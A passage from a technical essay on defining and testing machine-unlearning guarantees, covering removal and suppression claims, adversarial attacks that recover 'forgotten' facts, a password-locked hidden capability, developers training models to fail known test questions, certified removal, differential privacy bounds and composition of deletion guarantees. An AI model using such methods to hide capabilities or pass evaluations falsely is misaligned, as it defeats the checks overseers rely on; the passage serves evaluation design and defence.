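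An adversary with query access can also detect that one model descends from another. Language models tend to memorize examples from late in training better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to trace models to parents trained on shuffled data. They measured the probabilities that a model assigned to the suspected parent's training examples and checked whether these correlated with the order of the examples in training. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance that an independent model would show such a strong correlation was at most about 1 in 100 million.

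That result is a problem for the suppression claim as well as for computational unlearning, because the suppression claim covers every distinguisher with q queries and t steps, including one that knows the order of O's training data. Such a distinguisher might tell T and R apart even if they were equally bad at Korean. Kuditipudi and colleagues studied fine-tuned models in general, so unlearning may weaken the signal, but a developer has no reason to count on that. A suppression claim therefore also needs either a limit on which differences count or a query limit too low for this kind of test.

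The strict game makes more sense for privacy, because a person who withdraws a medical record may be harmed if anyone learns that it was ever in the data. Even then, a test that matches internal units shows only that T came from O, and nothing about the record. Although passing the game is strong evidence that an intervention worked, failing it is weak evidence that anything dangerous remains.

### How the removal claim avoids this fault

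The removal claim compares only how often someone can pass K, the test of Korean. An adversary may discover that T descends from O, but this matters only if it helps them pass K.

The simulator matters here because it can use a different strategy from the adversary's. Suppose an adversary first checks the weights for signs of O. If it finds them, it fine-tunes the model on a little Korean and submits the result; otherwise it gives up. It may often pass K with T but will always fail with R, even if the two models learn Korean equally fast. Running this adversary on both models would show a large but meaningless gap. The simulator can skip the check, fine-tune R, and pass as often as the adversary does with T. A developer testing a removal claim should therefore look for the best attack on each model and compare the results, instead of running a single attack on both.

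A simulator isn't enough by itself. In Lindell's account of encryption, the simulator has to imitate everything the eavesdropper sees. If a simulator for model weights had to start from R and produce weights that nobody could tell from T's, every sign of descent would count again. The removal claim avoids this because it compares only one outcome, in one direction. But such a claim depends heavily on the choice of K, and a poor choice leads to the opposite mistake.

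### When the comparison is too weak

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues compared a common measure of unlearning with the results of deliberate attacks. Microsoft Research summarised the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers used TOFU, a dataset of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the full dataset, then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the fictitious authors, or 40 questions.

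The common measure, forget quality, comes from TOFU's statistical test, which compares the model with a retrained one. A score near 1 means the test found almost no difference on the forgotten questions. The test covers a very restricted class of distinguishers, limited to plainly worded questions and one kind of statistic.

For the attacks, Gupta and colleagues had a second language model write and refine eight types of adversarial question. A third model scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct answer each reply gave away. They counted an attack as successful if the score was above 0.2.

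| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model away from the forgotten answers, while RMU disrupts its internal representation of them. The first three had forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999, but attacks still succeeded 72.8 to 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent without unlearning. RMU had the lowest forget quality and the highest attack success rate of the four, at 84.3 per cent. The first three methods also had forget quality above 0.92 when the forget set contained 400 questions, so the small number of questions doesn't fully explain their high scores.

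These results are a good reason not to rely on forget quality alone, but they don't measure how far the treated models fall short of a removal or suppression claim. Both claims require a comparison with the reference model, and Gupta and colleagues report no attack results for a model trained without data on the two authors. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly. In the paper's leading example, a treated model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti. A model could easily infer that from the name.

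One of the researchers checked ten replies and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had wrongly counted an answer the model invented as a leak. A retrained model would invent answers too, so it might also have a substantial success rate on this measure. NPO's excess would be about 43 percentage points if that rate were 30 per cent, but less than 3 if it were 70 per cent.

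But guesswork can't explain everything. In one reply that the human check confirmed, a treated model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons in public models treated to forget cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the treatments appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

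The choice of questions also had a large effect. Success rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent across the eight types of attack and the four methods. When Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95 per cent, counted as leaks. They measured these leaks by overlap with the wording of the correct answer, so this rate is not directly comparable with the others. Still, a tester who tried only translations might have concluded that the treated models had forgotten almost everything.

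The choice of inputs matters even when T and R are certified to be close. *The Unseen Threat* proves that two models can satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee and still be easier to tell apart than the guarantee suggests on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to mislead a particular model. The guarantee covers the random outcomes of training and unlearning as a whole, but the attacker chooses the examples after seeing one particular model.

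### Distinguishers limited to a task

Cryptographers usually ask for security against every efficient distinguisher. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the specifier choose the class of distinguishers. The paper is about programs that give each individual a probability, such as a cancer patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each patient either survives or doesn't, so nobody can check an individual probability directly.

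Their definition compares two kinds of record. One contains a patient's details and what actually happened. The other contains a patient's details and an invented outcome, drawn at random with the probability that the program predicted. For every distinguisher A in the chosen class, the definition requires

|Pr[A(patient, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(patient, invented outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no distinguisher in the class can find the pattern. A program that gives every patient a 1/2 probability of survival then satisfies the definition, although it is wrong about every patient. A distinguisher from a larger class might find the pattern and tell the program's predictions from the real outcomes. The guarantee therefore has to specify the class of distinguishers, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity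 of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes as determined in advance.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing the program. At the first level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's predictions for those patients. At the third, it can also query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can also read the code. The second level is closely related to checking that predictions are accurate within each group on a chosen list. For instance, about 70 per cent of the women over 60 to whom the program gives a 70 per cent chance of survival should survive. At this level, choosing the class largely means choosing which groups matter.

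Limiting the class of distinguishers also makes the guarantee achievable. For distinguishers of size s (the number of elementary operations in a circuit) and permitted error ε, Dwork and colleagues show that a program of size at most about s/ε² can satisfy the first two levels. Halving ε therefore makes this bound about four times as large. Under plausible assumptions, they prove that the upper two levels can require far larger programs, whose size is not always polynomial in s and 1/ε. Because these levels are more demanding, they argue that auditors should be able to query a program and not just see its past predictions.

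### A family of tests for Korean

The same idea can make a removal claim testable. The family below is new. It borrows the idea of a chosen class from Dwork and colleagues, but puts the reference model R in place of the real world and compares in one direction only. Each test F in the family has four parts:

1. **Preparation.** The examiner may leave the model as it is, rescale its weights, fine-tune it on up to a million tokens of Korean using any of a listed set of algorithms and settings, or give it up to fifty pages of Korean grammar and vocabulary. The examiner may also combine these.
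2. **Task.** The model translates a letter, answers questions about a story, or predicts the next word in a news article, using texts that it has not seen.
3. **Form.** The text is in Korean script, Latin letters or Base64. Another program may reword the instructions until it reaches a stated number of queries.
4. **Result.** A grader checks only whether the content is right. The test outputs 1 if at least 60 per cent of the answers are correct, and 0 otherwise.

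The claim is that for every F in the family,

Pr[F(T) = 1] ≤ max Pr[F′(R) = 1] + g.

Here F′ ranges over the tests that have the same task, form and pass mark as F and a budget no larger than F's plus the allowance c. Taking the maximum over F′ serves the same purpose as the simulator, because R may need different preparation from T to reach its best performance.

Only the final 1 or 0 counts, so the examiner may notice that T has O's writing style or matches O unit by unit, but cannot report this as a failure. A model that needs only five pages of grammar where R needs fifty does fail, because the family of tests includes one that provides only five pages.

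Passing every test in the family is weaker than satisfying the removal claim. Suppose T produces fluent Korean, but only after a prompt that begins with a secret 20-character password. The tests are unlikely to contain the password, so T will probably pass them all. But T violates the removal claim, which covers every adversary within the budget, including one that has the password built in. A developer should therefore limit the claim by its outcome, success at Korean tasks, and leave the adversary free to use any method within its budget. The developer should publish the family as a description of the evidence for the claim.

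Before using the family, the examiner should try it on models whose status is already known, as in the following table.

| Control model | Correct result | Likely fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O, without treatment | Fail | The tasks are too hard, or the grader misses correct answers. |
| O after training to copy R's outputs | Fail | The preparation is too weak to recover hidden Korean. |
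| A second model trained only on English | Pass | The tests respond to ordinary variation between training runs. |
| R with an asterisk after each reply | Pass | The grader responds to style. |

The first two controls detect a family that is too weak, and the other two detect one that is too strong. Forget quality was never tested with a control like the second, and Brimhall and colleagues' definition would fail the fourth. For an expensive model, the examiner can run the controls at a smaller scale.

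### Who should choose the family

A developer who is the only one choosing the tests has a reason to pick easy ones, and even an honest developer may favour a measure that suits the method. Gupta and colleagues provide an example with SPUL, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned prompt to steer the model away from answers it is meant to forget. As the forget set grew from 40 to 400 questions, SPUL's score on its creators' own measure fell only from 64.1 to 59.5 per cent, while its forget quality fell from 0.266 to about 0.001.

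A regulator or another body that answers to the people at risk should decide which tasks count as dangerous and how well a model must perform them, since this is partly a question about acceptable risk. Specialists in the subject should advise that body. Outside testers should choose the preparations and the ways of searching for questions, because they have a reason to find attacks that the developer missed. They need the weights of both T and R, since they could not try anything new with only a record of past scores.

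Everyone should agree on the rules for the family of tests before the testers see any results, and the testers should then write new questions that follow those rules. If the developer knew the exact questions, it could train the model to fail only those. The developer should still be able to challenge a test by showing that it rejects a second clean model. Outside testers can also choose badly, and a developer shouldn't have to answer for differences that don't make anyone less safe.

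## Setting the size of the bound and testing it

Once everyone has agreed on the tests, a claim still needs a value for g, the gap or advantage it permits. Cryptographers often avoid choosing a number by requiring the advantage to be negligible. They can do this because they know how to make their systems as strong as they like, which nobody knows how to do with a trained model.

### Why "negligible" doesn't fit a single model

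A cryptographic scheme is a family of systems, one for each value of the security parameter n. Lengthening a key from 128 to 256 bits adds little work for its users but squares the number of keys an attacker has to try. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p, so 2^−n is negligible but 1/n² isn't.

This definition describes the advantage as n grows and doesn't limit it at any particular n. A function that equals 1 up to n = 1,000 and 2^−n afterwards is negligible, yet a scheme with that advantage would give no protection at n = 1,000. A developer releases one model, so a promise of negligible advantage doesn't commit them to anything. In Brimhall and colleagues' definition of computational unlearning, the procedure that sets a network's starting weights takes a security parameter as input. But ResNet-18, the network in their experiments,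 has no setting that makes attacks exponentially harder.

Making the model larger doesn't have this effect either. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, the computing needed for recovery rose roughly in proportion to size from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, but larger models also cost the developer more to train.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that restructures the weights to slow fine-tuning. It provably slows attackers who don't adapt to it. But the paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed by enlarging the model, and that the necessary enlargement grows only linearly. This proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. Some other kind of defence might provide exponential protection, but nobody has found one.

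### Naming the number

Cryptographers also use concrete security, which replaces "efficient" and "negligible" with numbers. A concrete claim is that no adversary running for at most t steps and sending at most q queries has an advantage above g. For instance, someone who can try 2^60 of the 128-bit keys will find the right one with probability 2^−68.

The removal and suppression claims already have this form. For example, a removal claim for the bilingual model might allow the adversary one exaFLOP of computing and a million tokens of Korean, and set g at 0.05 (these figures are invented). The right value of g depends on how many people might try and how bad each success would be. If 1,000 people attack the model and each is 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than with the reference model, about 50 more will succeed. That may be acceptable if the removed capability is Korean, but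 not if it is the ability to help build a weapon.

### Certified removal

A developer can support a value of g with experiments or with a proof. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the best-known provable standard, certified removal. Certified removal requires the (ε, δ) inequality from the discussion of removal and suppression to hold for every dataset and any single example removed from it. Retraining without the example satisfies this with ε = δ = 0.

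Weights close to those of a retrained model can still reveal the removed data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless the model has trained on a particular example. If an approximate method shrinks that weight to 0.001, anyone who looks at it can still tell that the example was in the data. Their method therefore adds a random term to the training objective. To remove an example, it moves the weights approximately to where retraining would have put them, and the randomness hides the remaining error. These errors add up with each removal, so the developer must retrain once they exceed a preset limit.

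On a task of recognising scenes in photographs, supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, and each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. But the proof covers only linear models with a convex loss, meaning that any local minimum of the training error is also the lowest possible value, which isn't true of neural networks.

Differential privacy is a stronger condition than certified removal because it requires the inequality to hold between models trained with and without any one example, before anyone asks for a removal. A developer who trains this way can therefore satisfy both certified removal and deletion-as-control by doing nothing when a request arrives. Certified removal doesn't require differential privacy, however. A nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentially private, because it stores its training examples and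 copies the label of the closest one, but deleting an example from its store removes it perfectly.

### From ε to advantage

A short calculation converts ε and δ into an advantage. Let a be the probability that a distinguisher answers "real" when it has the treated model, and b the probability when it has the reference model. The inequality gives a ≤ e^ε b + δ. Applied to the opposite answer with the models exchanged, it also gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ. Adding the two and rearranging gives

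a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, treat differential privacy as a limit on the errors of a statistical test, which leads to the same bound. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) states the bound in this form. The bound holds even for a distinguisher with unlimited computing power, and it improves on the earlier value of g, e^ε − 1 + δ, which is above 1 when ε = 1 and so excludes nothing.

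The table below shows the limits when δ = 0. The last column applies to a distinguisher that receives one of the two models at random and guesses which it is.

| ε | Largest possible advantage | Best rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99% |

Researchers often set ε to 1, which allows a large advantage. But when successes are rare, the original inequality is much stricter than the table suggests. If an attacker passes the Korean test 1 per cent of the time with the reference model, ε = 1 allows at most 2.7 per cent with the treated model. A developer should therefore publish ε and δ as well as the advantage.

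The calculation assumes that the distinguisher doesn't have the original model. Guo and colleagues' guarantee averages over the random term used in training, but someone with the original model can see the effect of the particular term the developer drew. Brimhall and colleagues suggest that certified removal with a tight enough bound may work as an alternative to their definition when the adversary doesn't have the original model.

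### One document or a thousand

Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for a group of documents than for one, as does deletion-as-control. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rule: for k examples, ε becomes kε and δ becomes k·e^(kε)·δ. A model with ε = 0.1 for one document therefore has ε = 1 for ten, and the permitted advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.46. For 50 documents, the advantage is 0.99.

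For 1,000 documents, ε is 100, and the limit on the advantage is within 10^−43 of 1. No advantage can exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee excludes practically nothing. The documents may have left little trace in the model, but this ε is not evidence that they did.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter language model, shows how much the unit matters. Google trained it from the start with differential privacy, limiting each example's influence on an update and adding noise. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and it treats repeated sequences as separate units. Training could include the same document up to seven times. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, the group rule gives an ε of 14 and allows an advantage above 0.99999. The guarantee is weaker still for a dangerous topic that fills thousands of sequences,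 as some may.

The developers also checked about a million samples of training text and found none that the model had memorised, even approximately. That is better than the guarantee requires for repeated text, but they tested only whether the model would continue a passage when given its first 50 tokens.

### Does differential privacy make models useless?

Brimhall and colleagues prove that differentially private noise makes a model useless in the case where a developer leaves the model unchanged, adds noise to its answers, and responds to a deletion request only by drawing fresh noise. This method satisfies the query-access version of computational unlearning only if δ is negligible and ε is at most ln(1 + a negligible amount).

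Suppose the adversary asks the developer to forget all the training data. The reference model has learned nothing, while the treated model is still the original with new noise. If nobody can tell the two models apart, the original can't have been noticeably more useful than an untrained network.

The argument depends on requiring the advantage to be negligible. By the group rule, the ε for a whole dataset is the ε for one document multiplied by the number of documents. A negligible quantity stays negligible when multiplied by any polynomial, so protection for one document extends to all of them. But if ε is fixed at 0.1 per document, the total for a million documents is 100,000, and the guarantee doesn't limit how the trained model can differ from an untrained one.

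A developer who replaces "negligible" with a number also needs to state the largest forget set the claim covers. If the developer promises an advantage of at most 0.05 for every possible forget set, including the whole dataset, then by the same argument the unchanged model could pass any test of usefulness at most 5 percentage points more often than an untrained one. Brimhall and colleagues suggest allowing a bounded, non-negligible advantage, and they don't extend their conclusion to noise added during training.

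*VaultGemma* is evidence that a fixed ε makes a model much less useful, but not useless. It scored 11.2 per cent on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and 6.0 for the older GPT-2. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what the same three models wrote was factually correct. On topics in AI, the averages were 43.2 per cent for VaultGemma, 51.9 for Gemma 3 and 27.7 for GPT-2. On science, VaultGemma was barely ahead of GPT-2, at 39.5 against 39.1.

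### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues extended certified unlearning to neural networks without assuming anything about the shape of the loss. Their main method works as follows:

1. Scale down the original model's weights if their overall size exceeds a limit.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to every weight.
3. Stop when the noise has hidden the starting point well enough to meet the chosen ε and δ.
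4. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning to repair the damage.

Here ε covers the entire forget set, so removing 1,000 documents doesn't multiply it by 1,000. This makes the certificate much better suited to removing a dangerous topic. However, the reference is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy treatment, so both models may perform poorly. A utility clause should instead use a retrained model without that treatment as its reference.

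Koloskova and colleagues trained two networks in full, one with about 4,000 weights and one with about 20,000. They removed a random tenth of the data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The treated network needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for a retrained network.

They also froze a ResNet-18 that had trained on public images and unlearned only a small three-layer network on top of it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this reached 60 per cent accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. When trained with differential privacy, that small network never got above 20 per cent accuracy, even with ε = 50. Freezing most of the network works if that part never saw the forget set, but a language model that learned a dangerous topic in pretraining may have traces of it in any layer.

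Adding noise to every weight becomes more damaging as networks grow. When Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, did this to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and didn't recover in 300 further steps. Their alternative adds noise to one block of weights at a time. They tested it on a network with 4.36 million weights, on ResNet-18 and on ViT-Tiny, with δ = 0.00001 and various values of ε. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it removed one of the ten classes in under a minute and got 83.4 per cent test accuracy, while retraining took 46 minutes and got 86.1 per cent.

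The improvement depends on a weaker guarantee. The earlier certificate holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. Dolgova and Stich argue that this makes it hard for unlearning to be both useful and much faster than retraining. If a short treatment reliably produces a good model from the original, the certificate implies that it will also do so fairly reliably from random weights, so the treatment would be a faster way to train from scratch.

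Dolgova and Stich assume only that the original and retrained models are within a certain distance of each other, which they estimate from ten pairs of training runs. If the pairs are independent, an eleventh has one chance in eleven of being further apart than all ten, so the estimate is a weak basis for a guarantee with a δ of one in 100,000. But they present the certificate as conditional on the distance, and a developer who later finds a larger distance can recalculate ε without repeating the unlearning.

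These certificates also leave a gap if people choose what to delete after seeing the model. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, give an example in which the model is the sum of its data. One dataset is −2, −1 and 2, and the other is −2, 1 and 2. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first dataset leaves a sum of 2 and the second leaves −2. Retraining is exact, but the new sum reveals whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

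ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the language models in *Deep Ignorance* have hundreds of times more. Developers still have to rely mainly on trials for models that large.

### What trials can establish

With the 128 games that Brimhall and colleagues ran, the success rate of an adversary that wins about half the time has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/128), or 4.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or 9 points either way. The margin on the advantage is twice as wide, about 17 points, so an adversary that wins exactly 64 games could have a true advantage of 0.17. Narrowing this margin to one point would take about 38,000 games, and each may require a newly trained model.

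Trials are better at refuting a claimed ε than at confirming it. Suppose a distinguisher sees one model at a time and correctly identifies it in 80 per cent of 128 trials. Its estimated advantage is 0.6, which requires an ε of at least ln(1.6/0.4), or about 1.4. But the lower end of the margin of error is about 73 per cent, almost exactly the highest accuracy that ε = 1 allows, so the tester needs more trials before rejecting a claim of ε = 1.

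If an attack fails in all 300 independent trials, a tester can say with about 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is no higher than 1 per cent. An attack that worked 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of failing every trial. A true rate of 0.5 per cent would still be plausible, and someone who repeated the attack 1,000 times at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Showing by trials alone, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failures in a row.

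The attempts also have to be independent. If 300 prompts consist of 30 ideas with ten rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

Grading errors widen the uncertainty further. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the chance of n trials underestimating the true rate by at least s is at most exp(−2ns²). About 600 trials give a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The certificate then adds the estimated error rates of its two automatic classifiers, plus margins for the uncertainty in those estimates. For a judge as unreliable as the one in Gupta and colleagues' study, this correction could be much larger than the 5 points.

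An attack can also appear to succeed because of the data. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) considers tests in which an attack guesses whether an example came from the forget set or from data the model never saw. Attacks classify some examples as training data whatever the model trained on, so even a perfectly retrained model may seem to leak. The paper's game averages over all ways of dividing the data, so each example is equally likely to be in either group and every attack has an advantage of exactly zero against a retrained model. A version that needs less computation swaps the two groups and repeats the test.

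Tu and colleagues define the quality of an unlearning method by its best possible attacker, but a tester can try only some attacks, so the measured quality is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. In the earlier Korean example, even millions of failed prompts would give no bound on what someone with the secret password could do. For the bound in the template, a developer should give either a proved ε and δ with their assumptions, or a measured rate with the attack, the number of independent attempts and the confidence level.

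## How guarantees combine, and how they fail to

A bound on g describes a model in the situation analysed. After release, people build the model into larger programs, train it further and combine it with other models, and the developer may publish new versions. Cryptographers can often prove that a guarantee still holds under this kind of use, but model weights only partly meet the conditions of those proofs. Some guarantees that hold for one deletion, one answer or one model fail when there are many.

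### Canetti's composition theorem

Suppose a programmer designs a messaging service around the ideal channel described earlier, which leaks only the length of each message. The finished service must use real encryption instead. Canetti's composition theorem gives a condition under which the programmer can make this swap without reanalysing the whole service.

Let F be the ideal channel and ρ the real encryption protocol. The condition is that for every adversary A there is a simulator S such that, for every environment Z,

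EXEC(ρ, A, Z) ≈ EXEC(F, S, Z).

EXEC is the verdict, "real" or "ideal", that Z reaches at the end, and ≈ means that the probability of each verdict differs by at most a negligible amount. Now let π be any efficient protocol that uses F, and let π[ρ] be the same protocol with ρ in its place. Under the theorem, for every A there is a simulator S′ such that, for every Z,

EXEC(π[ρ], A, Z) ≈ EXEC(π[F], S′, Z).

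Any security the programmer proved for the service with ideal channels therefore also holds with real ones. If the service uses m channels and each replacement of an ideal channel with a real one changes the probability of a verdict by at most g, then replacing them all, one at a time, changes it by at most mg.

The proof treats π and Z together as one larger environment that uses a channel, which is either ρ or F. If Z could distinguish π[ρ] from π[F], this larger environment could distinguish ρ from F, which the condition rules out. The argument works only because the condition covers environments that, like π, send a message, read the output and use it to choose the next message. A distinguisher that only receives a record at the end can't do this, so a definition limited to such distinguishers wouldn't support the theorem.

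The same argument extends the suppression claim to software built on the model, though this application is new. A program that only sends prompts can count as part of the distinguisher. If the program, its users and the tester together use at most q queries and t steps, replacing the reference model R with the treated model T changes the result of any test by at most g. For example, if a translation service sends 20 prompts per document, a claim with q = 1,000 covers only the first 50 documents.

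### What surrounds a released model

For released weights, the environment contains everything that people might combine with T:

- further training, whether by an attacker or by a company with an innocent purpose;
- other models, which people can run alongside T or merge with it by averaging the weights;
- the original model O, if it has leaked or the developer once published it, and other treated versions of O;
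- retrieved documents, search engines and other tools.

The removal claim still holds after further training, as long as the training and any later attack together stay within the budget b. If a company fine-tunes T and an attacker downloads the result, the company's training and the attack count as a single adversary against T.

Other models need an addition to the claim. Let z stand for whatever else is available. The stronger claim, also new, gives z to both sides:

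Pr[A(weights of T, z) passes K] ≤ Pr[S(weights of R, z) passes K] + g.

This must hold for every z on an agreed list. If z includes O, both sides can pass the Korean test. The inequality is then true but useless, since anyone who has O doesn't need T.

An invented example shows why the claim has to mention z. A developer writes the weights of O as a bit string w, draws a random string r of the same length, and releases two English-only models. One model's file stores r in unused space, and the other's stores w ⊕ r. Each string is perfectly random by itself, so a simulator can draw its own, and each model satisfies the original removal claim with no gap. But anyone with both files can XOR the two strings to recover O. The stronger claim correctly fails for each model because z can include the other model's file.

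Canetti's theorem also requires that separate parts of a system share no secrets, such as one key used for two channels, unless the analysis accounts for the sharing. Treated models made from the same original may share a great deal, so a developer can't assume that a removal claim holds for two of them together just because it holds for each one.

### Many deletions and several collectors

Canetti's theorem doesn't apply directly to deletion-compliance, which has no ideal functionality for a protocol to call. Garg and colleagues prove two composition results of their own.

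One composition result covers repeated deletions by a single data collector. If the gap between the real and ideal worlds is at most ε₁ when users delete one message, it is at most kε₁ when they delete k messages. With an ε₁ of 0.001, the limit is 0.05 for 50 messages, but for 1,000 messages it is 1, which does not rule out any gap.

The result holds only if the requests are "oblivious", meaning that the content and timing of each deleted message don't depend on the collector's replies to the others. People who each fill in a survey usually meet this condition. The proof removes one message at a time and treats the other k − 1 as part of the environment. Under the definition, the requester cannot pass replies to the environment, so the other messages must not depend on the reply to the one removed.

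The other result covers several collectors with the same users. If two collectors each comply, the pair also complies, again for oblivious requests, and with k collectors the error grows by at most a factor of k. The collectors must run independently, each with its own memory. The result therefore applies to two companies that each train a model and handle their own deletions, but not to a company that merges the two models or trains one on the other's outputs.

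Both results start from a strict definition that even perfect retraining can fail to meet. A developer might instead accept the weaker standard of retraining after each request, but repeated deletions then cause a different problem for people who never requested deletion.

### When one person's deletion exposes another

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses medians to illustrate the problem. Suppose five coworkers give their salaries of 21, 28, 35, 42 and 60 thousand to a service that publishes the median. If the number of salaries is even, the service publishes the lower of the middle two.

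The service first publishes 35. Alice, who earns 60, then asks it to delete her salary. That leaves 21, 28, 35 and 42, so the service now publishes 28, which is Bob's salary. This is exactly what the service would have published if Alice had never taken part. Yet Alice has learned Bob's salary by leaving, which she couldn't have learned from the first result.

Something similar can happen with k-means clustering, a real learning method. A program divides points into groups and publishes each group's centre, which is the average of its points. Cohen and colleagues simulated an attacker who owns some points on a line, deletes them one by one and watches two centres move. Sometimes a single point belonging to somebody else switches groups. If the left group had 10 points with an average of 4 and now has 9 with an average of 3.5, the point that left is 10 × 4 − 9 × 3.5 = 8.5. The attacker can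 often work out the group sizes from how the centres move, and the simulated attacker recovered points exactly several times in a run.

Publishing an exact median of secret salaries is arguably a bad idea even if nobody can delete records. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for a task that a service can perform privately on fixed data, but that exposes the data, whatever method the service uses, once people can delete records.

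Their construction starts with a counting task. The records are whole numbers from 1 to n, with repeats allowed. The service counts how often each number occurs and reports how many of the counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One record can change this answer by at most 1, so the service can achieve differential privacy by adding noise of about 1/ε.

The secret data D contain a random half of the numbers, once each. The attacker contributes 3n copies of every number, which leaves all the remainders unchanged. To count how many members of a set Q are in D, the attacker deletes two copies of each number in Q. The remainders are then as follows.

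| | Number in Q | Number outside Q |
|---|---|---|
| In D | 2 | 1 |
| Not in D | 1 | 0 |

Only numbers in both Q and D have a remainder of 2, so the service's answer is the size of their overlap, apart from the noise. The attacker then deletes a third copy of each number in Q, which restores the original remainders, and chooses another set. There are enough copies for n rounds. Dwork and Yekhanin had already shown that answers of this kind for n well-chosen sets reveal almost all of D unless the errors are on the order of √n, far more than the noise for a single answer.

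This attacker needs 3n² records to expose n/2. It needs far fewer in a modified task, which fixes n questions about D in advance and adds special records marked with a star. The number of stars determines which batch of questions the service must answer, so the attacker can move the service from one batch to the next by deleting stars. Going through all n questions in batches of t takes 3kn/t stars, where k allows for noise in counting the stars. If n is a million, t is 10,000 and k is 10, the attacker needs 3,000 stars.

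The resulting theorem has two parts:

1. On a fixed dataset, an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm can solve the task with high probability, with both ε and δ approaching zero as the dataset grows.
2. If an algorithm keeps solving the task after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost all the other records by deleting their own. The number of records the attacker needs must grow with the dataset, but it can grow as slowly as one likes.

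The δ in the first part shrinks more slowly than is usual in differential privacy, and with a smaller δ the attacker needs more records. The task is also artificial, and nobody has shown that language models leak this way. But the theorem rules out treating "as good as retraining" as a privacy guarantee for everyone in the dataset. It also applies to deletion-as-control and to Godin and Lamontagne's definition, since retraining satisfies both.

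### A guarantee for those who remain

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that compares what an observer sees after the deletions with what the observer could have computed without them. Let M be the method that publishes results, D the initial data and y₁, …, y_k the deleted records. There must be a simulator Sim such that

Sim(M(D), y₁, …, y_k) ≈ (M(D), M(D, y₁), …, M(D, y₁, …, y_k)).

The simulator gets the first published result and the deleted records, and must reproduce every later result. Stronger versions let the attacker choose the order of deletions, or decide along the way whose records to take over. Publishing a sum meets the definition, because the simulator can subtract each deleted number from the first total. In the salary example, the simulator gets only the first median, 35, and Alice's salary, 60. It cannot produce the later median of 28 from these, so publishing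 the exact median does not meet the definition.

The definition allows the first result to reveal anything, and later results to reveal anything about the deleted records. This can make a service more accurate. For example, a service can publish a total with differentially private noise and then subtract each number that somebody deletes. The remaining people stay protected, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. If the service also had to protect the deleted numbers, the error would have to grow at least as fast as log k. For tasks that fail the definition, Cohen and colleagues would give the simulator a stated piece of extra information about D, to show how much leaks.

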